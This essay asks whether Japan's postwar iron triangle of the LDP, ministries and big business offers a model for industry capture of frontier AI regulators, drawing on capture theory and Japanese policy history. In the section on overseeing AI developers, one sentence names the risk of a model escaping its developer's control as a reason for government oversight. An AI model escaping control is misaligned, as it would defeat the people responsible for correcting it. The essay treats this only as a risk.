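# Japan's iron triangle as a model for the capture of frontier AI regulators

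## Japan's iron triangle and the argument drawn from it

"Iron triangle" is a common name for the alliance of politicians, officials and businesses that shaped economic policy in postwar Japan. The alliance consisted of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed for most of the time since 1955; the central ministries, which drafted laws and regulated firms; and organised business, which financed the party and gave jobs to retired officials. Critics have blamed the alliance for lax regulation, especially the failures of oversight before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Governments elsewhere are now setting up offices to test and regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the staff of those offices work closely with the companies. This looks similar to Japan in some ways, but it is harder to say how much of the comparison applies, because AI companies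 do not have the role in state industrial policy that Japanese industry had, and no single party stays in power to protect them.

### Party, ministries and business

Two conservative parties merged in November 1955 to form the LDP and oppose the Japan Socialist Party together. The LDP governed without a break until 1993. After less than a year in opposition, it returned in 1994 in a coalition with the Socialists, and it has been in government ever since except from 2009 to 2012, when the Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ) held power. It lost its majority in both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, in the elections of 2024 and 2025, but won 316 of the 465 seats in the lower house on 8 February 2026. The Japanese commentary *高市マジックで壊される民主主義* (2026) points out that this was the first time since the war that a single party had held two thirds of that house.

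The LDP did much of its work in committees, each devoted to one policy field. Officials from the relevant ministry, industry representatives and the LDP's own specialists settled policy in and around these committees, according to *“Iron Triangle” of Policymaking Persists Under DPJ Government* (2012), a column on the website Nippon.com. The specialists were the *zoku* ("tribe") politicians, legislators who concentrated on one field and spoke for its industry and its ministry. Cabinets seldom met resistance from their own party afterwards, so a ministry or trade association could most easily get its policy through by winning over the LDP politicians in its field.

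Two ministries mattered most. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001, planned the structure of Japanese industry, controlled foreign trade and oversaw supplies of raw materials and energy. The Ministry of Finance (MOF) prepared the budget, made tax policy and, until 1998, supervised the banks. Officials widely used administrative guidance, informal instructions that firms followed although no law required them to. Firms had good reason to comply because officials also influenced loans, licences, import permits and tax concessions. The political scientist Gerald Curtis (2002) writes in *Politicians and Bureaucrats* that Japan's bureaucrats were arguably more powerful than those in any other modern democracy. They held the information, and politicians had hardly any staff who could check it. But Curtis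 also describes the bureaucracy as a collection of largely independent, often competing ministries, none of which could set overall policy.

The main representative of business was Keidanren, a federation founded in 1946 whose members came to include about 750 of the country's largest corporations and 110 manufacturers' associations. Many big firms also belonged to a *keiretsu*, a group of companies that owned small stakes in one another and clustered around a core bank. This arrangement protected them from takeovers and stock market swings. Keidanren and the other top business groups were the LDP's largest source of funds, which they gave through a joint fund-raising body.

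LDP politicians needed money and votes, which industry organised itself to deliver. In return, firms received subsidies, protection and regulation they could accept. Ministry officials wrote the policies that politicians put their names to, and kept their control over industry and a good deal of freedom from political interference. Officials also stood to gain jobs after retirement. Under the practice called *amakudari*, "descent from heaven", retiring officials moved into senior posts in companies and public bodies, usually arranged by their ministry, and some went into politics. Colignon and Usui (2001), in *The Resilience of Japan's Iron Triangle*, regard these moves as the basic mechanism that held the triangle together. A company that hired a retired official had someone who knew whom to call at the ministry, which could in turn learn what was happening inside the company.

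The members of the alliance sometimes disagreed. The Liberal Democratic Party pushed through tax cuts that the Ministry of Finance opposed. For at least ten years it also refused to introduce a consumption tax that the ministry wanted, because its legislators feared losing their seats. Scholars still disagree about whether politicians, bureaucrats or business led the alliance.

### A term from Washington

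Curtis notes that many Japanese use "iron triangle" for what they take to be a uniquely incestuous relationship, although the phrase originated in the United States. There it described the dealings among bureaucrats, industry lobbyists and members of the relevant congressional committees. Barry Popik's *Iron Triangle* quotes the journalist Theodore H. White, who reported in 1973 that political scientists were already using the phrase about Washington. Colignon and Usui observe that American writers on Japan then applied it to Tokyo. Japanese scholars use it too, and the political scientist Masumi uses it mainly for something other than accusation. In his account, the triangle promoted Japan's rapid growth, and the social changes that followed from growth later forced the triangle to change.

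The term's American origin matters for any comparison with AI because it suggests that an iron triangle doesn't need a permanent ruling party. In Washington, the political corner of the triangle was a committee with members from both parties, in a country where the presidency and Congress regularly change hands. In Tokyo, it was the LDP, which expected to win every election. The LDP's long hold on power may, however, explain why the Japanese triangle was so much tighter than the American one.

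### Frontier AI developers and the reasons for overseeing them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Definitions of "frontier" usually include danger as well as ability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. The European Union's AI Act presumes a model belongs in its "systemic risk" class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Governments have two main reasons to look inside these companies. The first is the scale of the possible harm, which can begin before a product reaches the market. A model might escape its developer's control, or thieves might steal it and use it to speed up work on biological or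 nuclear weapons. The second reason, which *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) stresses, is that outsiders can hardly check a company's safety claims, since the companies test their own models or hire the people who do.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is responsible for testing AI models. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a sharp turn for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

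### The argument, reconstructed

Several authors have come close to the comparison with Japan's iron triangle. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and those that discuss domestic safety regulation use American agencies as models, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Kierans and colleagues come closest. They cite Juraku and Sugawara's finding that the governance of nuclear power in Japan before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and they warn that AI companies could repeat the pattern when they use their most advanced systems internally, out of regulators' sight. But they focus on how an organisation handles risk and don't cover the LDP, its donors or the careers of ministry officials.

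A separate literature studies regulatory capture in AI policy, in which the industry uses its influence to turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026) sorts the industry's methods into 27 patterns and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more theoretical. Citing work by Thomas Metcalf, it attributes the danger to fast innovation, the gap between what companies and regulators know, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. These studies give reasons to expect capture of AI oversight that do not depend on the Japanese case.

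No published work appears to make the full comparison, covering party, ministry and industry together. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from scholarship on Japan, the theory of capture and the record of AI oversight so far.

1. Japanese regulators with close ties to an industry supervised it weakly.
2. The ties caused the weakness.
3. AI oversight bodies have the same kinds of tie to frontier AI developers, or are about to have them.
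4. In Japan, state promotion of the industry and long rule by one party sustained the ties. For AI, each of these conditions is either present or not needed.

Therefore AI oversight will be distorted in the same way.

The conclusion is a forecast, so it needs more support than most uses of history in this field. Hatz finds that writers on AI and nuclear technology often use the older case as a warning, a source of concepts or permission to think boldly, and that none of these uses requires the two cases to be closely alike. Transferring a policy or an outcome from one field to the other does require close similarity. Predicting that what happened in Japan will happen to AI oversight therefore requires all four premises. Using Japan only to show what can go wrong requires little more than the first two, and a single well-documented failure might be enough.

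### What would count against each premise

The claim of weak supervision rests largely on famous failures. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (APLN, 2020) recounts that the commission the Diet appointed to investigate Fukushima described the nuclear regulator's failure as "regulatory capture". But people study that regulator because the reactors melted down. A fair test would also include ministries that were just as close to their industries but had no disaster. If several of them enforced strict rules, the claim would apply only to particular agencies. It would also be weaker if regulators in other countries had made the same mistakes at about the same time despite being less close to their industries. "Weak" may also be the wrong word, because a ministry that controls loans and licences can use its closeness to a firm to give orders, and that kind of supervision might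 be misguided without being weak.

Even if supervision was weak, something other than the ties may have been the cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, judged that Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), and its technical support body had probably come to rely too much on experts from the industry. It also found that NISA showed little imagination about threats to the plants and concentrated on earthquakes, apparently at the expense of other risks. It suggested that the reliance on industry experts might partly explain this lack of imagination. That may be right, but if Japan had too few independent nuclear engineers, a regulator with no ties to the industry might also have overlooked the tsunami risk because it lacked the knowledge to see it.

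The evidence on retired officials is disputed in a similar way. Colignon and Usui report that the political scientist Kent Calder thought amakudari had only a marginal influence on the economy, because the officials mostly went to weaker firms. Nakano's study of the telecommunications ministry found that its officials went to the more profitable and prestigious companies, but concluded that the posts were spoils and that the officials had no effect on how the companies operated. That would not rule out earlier favoritism, since an official who hopes for a comfortable post may go easy on a firm years before joining it. Evidence that enforcement stayed the same as the ties grew or shrank would count heavily against the premise. Because there is no Japan without amakudari to compare against, such evidence has to come mostly from comparisons between ministries and between periods in the same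 ministry.

The comparison with AI depends on how similar the ties between companies and officials are, and contact alone is weak evidence of similarity. In late July 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the US government's framework for frontier AI and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Shortly afterwards, the administration announced that it had finished the framework but did not disclose its contents. Letting companies read and edit rules before the public can see them is reminiscent of the LDP's committees. However, officials in most democracies consult the firms they plan to regulate, and a White House official said the administration was talking to many more companies than those three.

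Hiring might offer a closer match. The Carnegie Endowment describes a Japanese practice called *amaagari*, "ascent to heaven", in which safety experts from the industry go to work for the regulator. An AI office that needs people who understand frontier models will be tempted to recruit them from the laboratories. The premise would fail, or at least narrow, if these offices drew their experts mainly from elsewhere, if they could examine models without depending on what the developers chose to show them, and if nothing in AI corresponded to the retirement posts that Japanese ministries arranged. Favours are also harder to trade when government is unpredictable. Japanese firms and officials dealt with one another for decades and knew what to expect, whereas five Democratic senators complained in a letter to the administration about its "unpredictable approach" to frontier AI.

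The fourth premise combines two separate conditions and can fail on either. To refute it, a critic would have to show both that a condition was essential in Japan and that it is missing for AI. If the premise fails, a causal claim about Japan could be correct and still not help predict what will happen with AI. For example, the ties may have weakened regulation in Japan only because the LDP was always there to protect them.

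Japanese ministries promoted their industries by helping to steer credit and licences towards chosen sectors, whereas frontier AI developers raise most of their money from private investors. If Japanese firms accepted close ties mainly to get that help, the premise about state promotion is doubtful. It is more plausible if a government's wish to win a technological race, such as the American race with China, is enough to make regulators reluctant to slow a company down.

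The early evidence is mixed on whether the triangle depended on one-party rule. Richard Samuels, in a study of Japan's energy industry that Colignon and Usui summarise, described the relation between ministries and firms as "reciprocal consent", in which firms accepted the state's jurisdiction over their markets and kept control of those markets in return. He thought this bargain lasted because Japan's institutions were politically stable, which suggests that frequent changes of government would have weakened it. The DPJ's time in office is a partial test. The party had campaigned against the triangle under the slogan "From concrete to people", aimed at the construction industry's closeness to the LDP, and once in power it set up a panel that cut some wasteful spending. By March 2012, according to the Nippon.com column, the bureaucracy had regained control of policy and industry was courting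 DPJ legislators with money and votes. If so, the ties could survive the LDP's loss of power. But the DPJ had by then governed for less than three years, with ministries and business groups that had developed under the LDP, and the LDP returned to office before the end of the year. The interruption was too short to show whether the ties would have survived a generation of regular changes of government.

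## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

Close ties between politicians, officials and firms are not enough to amount to regulatory capture, because these groups can trade favours for decades without making the public worse off. Scholars disagree about how common capture is and what would prove it.

### Stigler's theory and his evidence

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it, rather than protecting the public as many economists had assumed. The state can coerce people, which no firm can lawfully do, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Firms usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new competitors, who then share it. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics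 Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

An industry gives votes and money in return for such favours. Voters seldom resist, because each loses too little from any one favour to make it worth learning about. Stigler also predicted that a party its rivals cannot displace will invite industries to ask for protection and will demand more from them in return. This prediction fits the LDP rather well.

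Stigler's main evidence came from state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so if the limits served the railways, they should have been strictest where rail journeys were short. Stigler found that they were, and that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railway stations, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one station and so did not compete with the trains. Stigler also predicted that large, urban occupations would obtain state licences earliest, since a licence keeps competitors out, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he called them "not robust".

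Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that regulation in the public interest could have produced the same patterns. States with long rail journeys may have allowed heavier trucks because they were thinly populated and the trucks endangered fewer people. Licensing may have come first to places where customers most needed protection from incompetent practitioners. Showing that an industry gained from a rule therefore does not show why the rule exists.

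According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, thinks it fits trucking and licensing but doesn't easily explain the environmental rules that were spreading when Stigler wrote. Nuclear safety and AI oversight look more like environmental regulation, since their rules also impose costs on firms to protect other people.

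### A stricter definition

Later research paid more attention to how industries exert influence. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews work on regulators who take jobs in the industry, lobbyists who supply information, and firms that pressure officials instead of rewarding them.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, then proposed a demanding definition. An industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly steers the rules or their application away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

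- say what the public interest required, in terms definite enough for others to dispute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry deliberately worked for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Much famous evidence fails this standard. In an often-quoted letter from 1892, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and it would come to share the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter records what one man with a stake in the matter expected, not what the commission did. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to full proof, but even there they find the evidence of the industry's intent and action incomplete.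 They accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common error.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Under weak capture, the industry's influence has reduced the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it. They suspect that some weak capture is fairly common. A Japanese ministry could have been weakly captured and still have made its industry safer than it would have been with no regulator.

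Stigler worried about industries that acquire rules to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for the opposite case, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Critics of Japan's nuclear regulator have corrosive capture in mind, and it is the more obvious danger for AI safety rules. The kind Stigler described is also possible, because an AI developer might welcome costly rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

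### Capture through information and culture

Information capture arises because a regulator depends on the industry for what it knows. Legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, quoted in Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), describes an agency that acts in good faith but needs the firms' information and lacks the means to check it.

Too much information can have a similar effect. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) uses "information capture" to mean control gained in this way. American agencies must consider everything that outsiders submit about a proposed rule, and the law sets almost no limit on the amount. Wealthy firms can send technical comments, memoranda and petitions for years. Public interest groups lack the resources to read it all, so they drop out, and the agency faces a one-sided record and threats of lawsuits that come mostly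 from industry. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. The public would be no better protected in that last case, but it would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires that the industry intend it.

Kwak writes about cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's worldview. He argues that people more readily accept ideas from those they regard as part of their own group, those they look up to, and those they know socially. Experiments support the general tendency. In one study, people sorted into groups on trivial grounds gave more money to members of their own group. In another, players made more generous offers to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. These experiments do not show that these tendencies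 have changed any regulation.

Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff of a new American consumer protection bureau visited a large financial firm. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, who replied, "No, I'm one of you." The person actually worked for the firm's regulator, which kept staff on site. This is an example of an embedded regulator, one whose staff, careers, information or workplace are closely tied to the firms it oversees. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had a similar problem. In 2009 it asked Beim to investigate its supervision of banks, and he reported that many supervisors were too deferential to the banks. According to the website ProMarket, none of the supervisors seemed to be acting for personal gain.

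Cultural capture is very hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that every regulatory decision has several possible explanations and that there is almost no data on officials' social lives.

### Four things that resemble capture

Bribery buys a particular decision, whereas capture is a lasting change in how an agency regulates and may be legal at every step. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of decisions that favoured the industry, then left just over a year later for a senior job at a regulated company. This was bribery only if the two sides had agreed to trade the votes for the job, and capture only if the industry had brought about the decisions and they harmed the public. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish either.

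**A dual mandate** is a legal duty to both promote an industry and regulate its safety. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission both jobs for civilian nuclear power. If the commission licensed a reactor on easy terms, it may have been doing the promotional half of its work. The fault would then lie with the law, and replacing the officials would not fix it. But the industry may have lobbied for the promotional duty, in which case the capture happened in the legislature.

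Cooperation with industry experts is often sensible, because firms know their own products best. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they held against losses. In return, the banks gave it new powers to inspect them. This was defensible, since the banks' models might well have been better than a standard formula. But Kwak reports that the commission hardly used its new powers, so it was relying on calculations it made little effort to check.

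**Political control** means that officials carry out the wishes of elected leaders. In 2003 the federal regulator of national banks proposed to exempt them from many state laws. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The regulator went ahead with few changes. This looks like capture, but it could also be political control, because George W. Bush's elected administration often deregulated by overriding state rules. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have approved is less likely to count as capture. Capture and political control are harder to tell apart in Japan, where industry financed the party that gave officials their orders.

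### When an official gains by keeping quiet

Economists have also modelled capture as a bargain. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) offered an influential version. For example, the public may rely on an official to discover a firm's true costs or a defect in its plant. The official may find this information and then claim to have found nothing.

Let G be the value of this silence to the firm, and let R be the official's reward for reporting, such as a promotion. Favours are a wasteful way to pay someone, because the firm has to conceal them and the official may not be able to enjoy them openly. Each unit that the firm spends is therefore worth only 1/(1 + k) to the official, where k measures the waste. The firm will spend at most G, so collusion can pay when

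G/(1 + k) > R.

Suppose that silence is worth $12 million to the firm, k is 2 and the reward for reporting is worth $3 million. The firm's best offer is worth $4 million to the official, more than the reward, so a deal is possible. The firm must spend at least $9 million to match the reward, which leaves up to $3 million for the two sides to share. If stricter policing raises k to 5, the best offer is worth only $2 million and the official reports. Raising the reward to $5 million or changing the rules so that silence is worth only $6 million to the firm would also prevent the deal.

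The published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), recommends the last of these remedies, reducing what the industry stands to gain or lose. But contracts that guard against collusion in this way give firms weaker incentives to be efficient, so the public can lose even if no official ever takes a favour.

Suppose that k is 5, so a bribe no longer works, and the firm instead promises the official a job on retirement in ten years. The job will cost the firm $9 million. Hiring a retired official is legal, so less of the money is wasted. If k is 0.5 for a job, the job will be worth $6 million to the official when it starts, or about $3.7 million today at a discount rate of 5% a year. That is more than the $3 million reward for reporting, but reporting is still the better choice if the official thinks the chance of getting the job is below about 81%.

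No court would enforce such a promise. Once the official has kept quiet and retired, the firm can save $9 million by breaking the promise. An official who expects this will report the defect, so a one-time deal of this kind should fail.

Repeated dealing makes the promise credible. Suppose a different official faces the same choice every year. Each silence brings the firm $12 million in exchange for a future job that costs about $5.5 million in today's money, for a net gain of about $6.5 million. If the firm breaks its promises, serving officials will notice and stop keeping quiet. At any time it owes jobs to ten officials, and breaking all ten promises would save about $73 million. But it would lose future silences worth about $130 million, so it does better to keep its word. If the firm expects the arrangement to end in ten years, the remaining silences are worth only about $50 million,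 and it does better to cheat.

These figures are invented, but they show why a stable relationship matters so much. They also suggest why it might help for a ministry to arrange its officials' retirement jobs, as Japanese ministries did under *amakudari*. A ministry can keep track of which firms kept their promises after any one official has left, and nobody has to make an explicit deal. But the model applies only to officials who know about a defect and hide it, and an official who shares the firm's assumptions may never look for one.

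### Capture as an argument against regulation

People who want less regulation often cite capture as a reason. Stigler's followers tended to move quickly from evidence of capture to calls for deregulation, and Carpenter and Moss complain that people who casually allege capture often demand abolishing the agency instead of reforming it.

The same reasoning appears in debates about AI. *Law Proofing the Future* gives the danger of capture as one reason to avoid AI-specific laws, and argues that general laws on fraud, contracts and harm can handle most problems. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also doubts that a central regulator would work well, partly because of political incentives. He proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who volunteered for certification would gain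 protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

The risk of capture is a good reason to be careful about creating a regulator, but it justifies having none only if capture would probably be strong enough to leave the public worse off overall. The case for having no regulator is weakest for corrosive capture, where firms want weak rules and abolition would give them even weaker ones. Alternatives such as private certification can also fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the institutions it regulated and, by Kwak's account, seems to have attracted them by promising lax supervision. Private certifiers competing for AI developers' business might be tempted to do the same, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom.

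### Testing the evidence from Japan and AI

Evidence of capture, whether in Japan or in AI, has to show who gained, compared with what, and through which channel. Showing who gained requires a view of the public interest that was reasonable at the time. Kwak argues, in discussing the 2008 crisis, that a bad outcome does not prove the policy was bad, since a sensible policy can be unlucky. An accident at a nuclear plant therefore does not by itself show that the plant's regulator was captured. The evidence would be stronger if the regulator had known about a specific danger, had an affordable remedy available, and let the company delay the remedy.

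The right comparison depends on the claim. To test the effect of close ties, researchers can compare firms as well as ministries. For example, they could compare Japanese banks that hired retired officials with banks that did not, and check whether the two groups already differed before the hiring. Comparing a regulator with no regulation at all instead tests whether the capture was strong or weak.

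Different channels of capture should also leave different evidence. If officials go easy on firms in the hope of jobs, those who expect to need such jobs should be more lenient than others. Dependence on the industry's information should matter less once a regulator can run its own tests. Shared culture could make officials lenient even if they had no prospect of a job and could check everything themselves. The argument from Japan to AI does not require proof that companies intended to weaken oversight, because a regulator that misses a danger by honestly sharing a company's view still fails to protect the public. The channel still matters when choosing a remedy, because a ban on taking industry jobs would do little for an AI office whose main problem was that it saw only what developers chose to show it.

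## What party, ministries and business gave one another, and who led

Close ties to firms may help a ministry give them orders, but less so if the ministry answers to a party those firms fund. The effect of Japan's iron triangle on regulation therefore depended on what its members gave one another and which of them made the final decisions.

### Money for policy

Japanese companies give the LDP money mainly through a fund-raising body called the National Political Association. The investigative newsroom Tansa compiled 46 years of the association's records for *249 companies each donated over 100 million yen* (2025), and found 249 companies that had each given more than that amount, roughly $670,000. The banking group Mitsubishi UFJ gave the most, about 7.3 billion yen, followed by the bank Mizuho with 5.4 billion and Toyota with 4.1 billion. Even the largest total was only about $1 million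 a year, so the LDP did not depend on any one company. But the donors included banks, steelmakers, builders, railways and drug companies, and for many years Keidanren decided how much each of its members should contribute.

LDP politicians needed the money partly because of the electoral system. Until a reform in 1994, most districts elected several members to the lower house, but each voter had only one vote. To win a majority, the LDP had to run several candidates in the same district. They could not rely on the party's name to beat one another, so they built personal followings with gifts, favours and public works. Mogaki (2013), in *The Transformation of the Japanese State in an Era of Governance*, summarises the account of the legal scholar Mark Ramseyer and the political scientist Frances Rosenbluth, in which the LDP collected money from business, shared it among its supporters and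 pressed officials to give the donors regulatory protection.

The two sides seldom stated this exchange openly, but Keidanren came close in 2004, when it began grading the parties' policies from A to E and asking its members to donate on the basis of the grades. The LDP received an A or a B on nine of ten policies, and the opposition DPJ did on three. Keidanren stopped the grading and the calls for donations in 2010, the year after the LDP lost power, and resumed the calls in 2014, when the LDP was back in office.

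Scandals interrupted the arrangement but did not end it. Keidanren stopped allocating donations in 1974 and again in 1993, when the public was angry about money in politics. Takeo Miki, who became prime minister in December 1974, wanted to ban corporate donations, but the law that passed only capped them by company size. A 1994 law banned corporate donations to individual politicians but not to parties. The Diet was debating further reform bills in December 2025, and some observers suspected the government of delaying them, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Diet Starts Debates on Corporate Donation Reform Bills* (2025).

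This money shows that business wanted the LDP in office, but not that companies could buy a particular rule. A party committed to economic growth would have adopted many of the same policies anyway.

### Bills that the party sees first

Ministries draft most Japanese laws, but the LDP reviews each government bill before it goes to the cabinet and the Diet. The party's Policy Affairs Research Council has a division for each policy field. The relevant division examines the draft, and then the party's General Council approves it. Oku (2018) dates this procedure to 1955 and finds that bills passed through it smoothly from 1959, while The Japan Times' *LDP policy panel calls the shots, not Diet* (2004) traces the party's right to screen every bill to an informal agreement of the late 1960s. The review is the best chance to change a bill, because LDP members almost always vote as the party tells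 them.

Cabinet ministers were a weaker check on officials. The LDP's factions reshuffled the cabinet about once a year to share out the posts, so ministers had little time to learn their jobs and often ended up speaking for their ministries. Officials took their drafts directly to LDP legislators, which British civil servants may not do.

The LDP's review of bills still matters. In 2026 the Justice Ministry drafted a bill on retrials in criminal cases. LDP legislators criticised it harshly, and in April the party withheld its approval, as Adnkronos' *LDP Forgoes Approval of Retrial System Revision Bill* (2026) reported. The LDP accepted the bill in May, after the ministry revised it three times. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Ruling Parties OK Retrial System Reform Bill*, the final version generally bars prosecutors from appealing retrial orders.

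*Zoku* politicians gained their influence in these party committees, where years of work on one subject gave them expertise that most ministers lacked. Curtis writes that they used this influence to get what the industries that funded them wanted, and he blames them more than the bureaucracy for wasteful public works. A powerful legislator could also influence officials without going through their minister. In January 2002, the foreign ministry's top official barred two aid groups from a conference on Afghanistan without consulting the foreign minister, apparently because the LDP politician Muneo Suzuki had demanded it. The minister reversed the decision, and a public quarrel followed. The prime minister then removed both her and the official, and Suzuki gave up the chair of a Diet committee.

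### Guidance and advisory councils

Administrative guidance drew much of its force from the ministries' other powers, which until the late 1960s and 1970s included MITI's control over firms' imports of foreign technology. Guidance could be a written policy or a few words in an office, but it had to be legal. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson thought that firms complied partly out of respect for officials and partly because a ministry could retaliate against them on an unrelated matter. Until the late 1980s, large firms usually asked officials for advice before they asked lawyers.

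The same ministry usually promoted and regulated an industry. The political scientist Steven Vogel, whose work Mogaki reviews, points out that ministries used each role to help with the other. For example, officials who regulated prices could set them high enough to keep firms profitable. Guidance also left few public rulings, so it is hard for outsiders to judge afterwards how strict a ministry was.

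Industry could respond through advisory councils (*shingikai*), where business representatives and others discussed policy, often before the parties became involved. Officials also used the councils to influence business. In the welfare reforms of the 1980s, officials wanted some health insurance schemes to subsidise others, which set the interests of different industries against one another. They warned the large firms and unions on the councils that without reform they would face crushing welfare costs, and eventually won them over. The moderate opposition parties then softened their position too. A seat on an advisory council is therefore weak evidence that an industry controlled the outcome.

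### The fight over the cartel law

A dispute in the 1970s involved the party, the ministries and business. The Japan Fair Trade Commission enforces the Antimonopoly Act, a law against cartels and monopolies that dates from the American occupation. The commission is legally independent, but it long had a reputation for weak enforcement, as Onishi (2011) notes in *Can the New Antimonopoly Act Change the Japanese Business Community?* Earlier, in 1968, it resisted a merger between the steelmakers Yawata and Fuji. Yoshikawa (1983), in *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, recounts that the LDP attacked the commission and threatened to reorganise it, after which the commission approved the merger with some changes. The merged company, Nippon Steel, is fifth on Tansa's list of donors.

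The commission's position improved after the oil crisis of 1973, when wholesale prices rose by 40% and many firms colluded to profit from the inflation. Executives from twelve oil companies met five times that year at their trade association to agree on price increases. The commission filed criminal charges in February 1974. A court eventually convicted the companies but acquitted the association of illegally setting production quotas, because its leaders had reason to believe the quotas were legal. The court ruled that a ministry could guide companies one by one but could not invite them to act together.

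In September 1974 the commission proposed a tougher law, which set off a dispute among ministries and parties that Baba described at the time in *Industrial Concentration in Japan*. The commission wanted the power to break up dominant companies and to take away cartel profits through a surcharge, and it wanted large firms to disclose their costs. MITI and its business allies lobbied LDP legislators to weaken the plan, while opposition parties, consumer groups and many academics supported it.

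The LDP did not take the proposals seriously until Miki became prime minister. His predecessor, Kakuei Tanaka, had resigned in a scandal over his finances, and Miki adopted the reform to win back public support. In 1975 the party set up a committee to examine the Antimonopoly Act. Its chairman, Sadanori Yamanaka, often stayed up all night studying the bill with an official from the commission, and personally lobbied the politicians who opposed it. The Diet passed the bill in 1977, under the next prime minister, Takeo Fukuda.

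Business still got much of what it wanted. PYMNTS's *The 2013 Amendments to Japan's Anti-Monopoly Act* describes fierce opposition that forced compromises. The commission could break up a company only under narrow conditions, including a dominant share of a large market, high barriers to competitors and unusually high profits. The surcharge survived, but for manufacturers it was only 2% of sales during the cartel. A cartel that raised prices by 10% without losing customers would have gained about 9% of its sales, so it would have kept most of that gain even if the commission caught it. Observers generally describe enforcement in the 1980s as ineffective.

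MITI and organised business could not stop the law. They weakened it, but only by lobbying LDP legislators, which suggests that the party made the final decision. The commission had been just as formally independent in 1968, when the LDP sided with the steelmakers.

### Rival accounts of who led

Johnson argued in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) that the ministries led. He called Japan a "developmental state", in which officials chose the industries the country needed and guided firms towards them. Politicians protected the officials from interest groups and stepped in only when the officials went further than the public would tolerate. Johnson's evidence was that the economic ministries drafted nearly all legislation, controlled the budget and had no political appointees below the minister. They had also come through the American occupation almost intact. The occupation authorities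 purged about 1,800 civil servants, of whom 70% came from the Home Ministry, but only 42 from MITI's predecessor and nine from the Ministry of Finance.

Masayoshi Takemura, finance minister in the mid-1990s, told Curtis a story that seems to support Johnson. When Takemura insisted on a policy that his officials opposed, they told him they had already consulted a former prime minister, the LDP's policy chief and a leading Socialist, and all three disagreed with him. Officials also gave a television host material critical of Takemura just before he was due on the host's programme. This shows how weak a minister could be, but the officials defeated him partly by getting more powerful politicians to take their side, so it is less clear that politicians as a group were weak.

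Miwa and Ramseyer dispute the claim, common in accounts like Johnson's, that MITI's policies were "market-conforming". They argue that a policy either changes what the market does, and so does not conform to it, or has no effect. This overlooks that a policy can change the outcome while leaving firms to compete and respond to prices, which is roughly what Vogel means by the term. But their objection does show that growth in an industry MITI favoured does not prove that MITI caused it.

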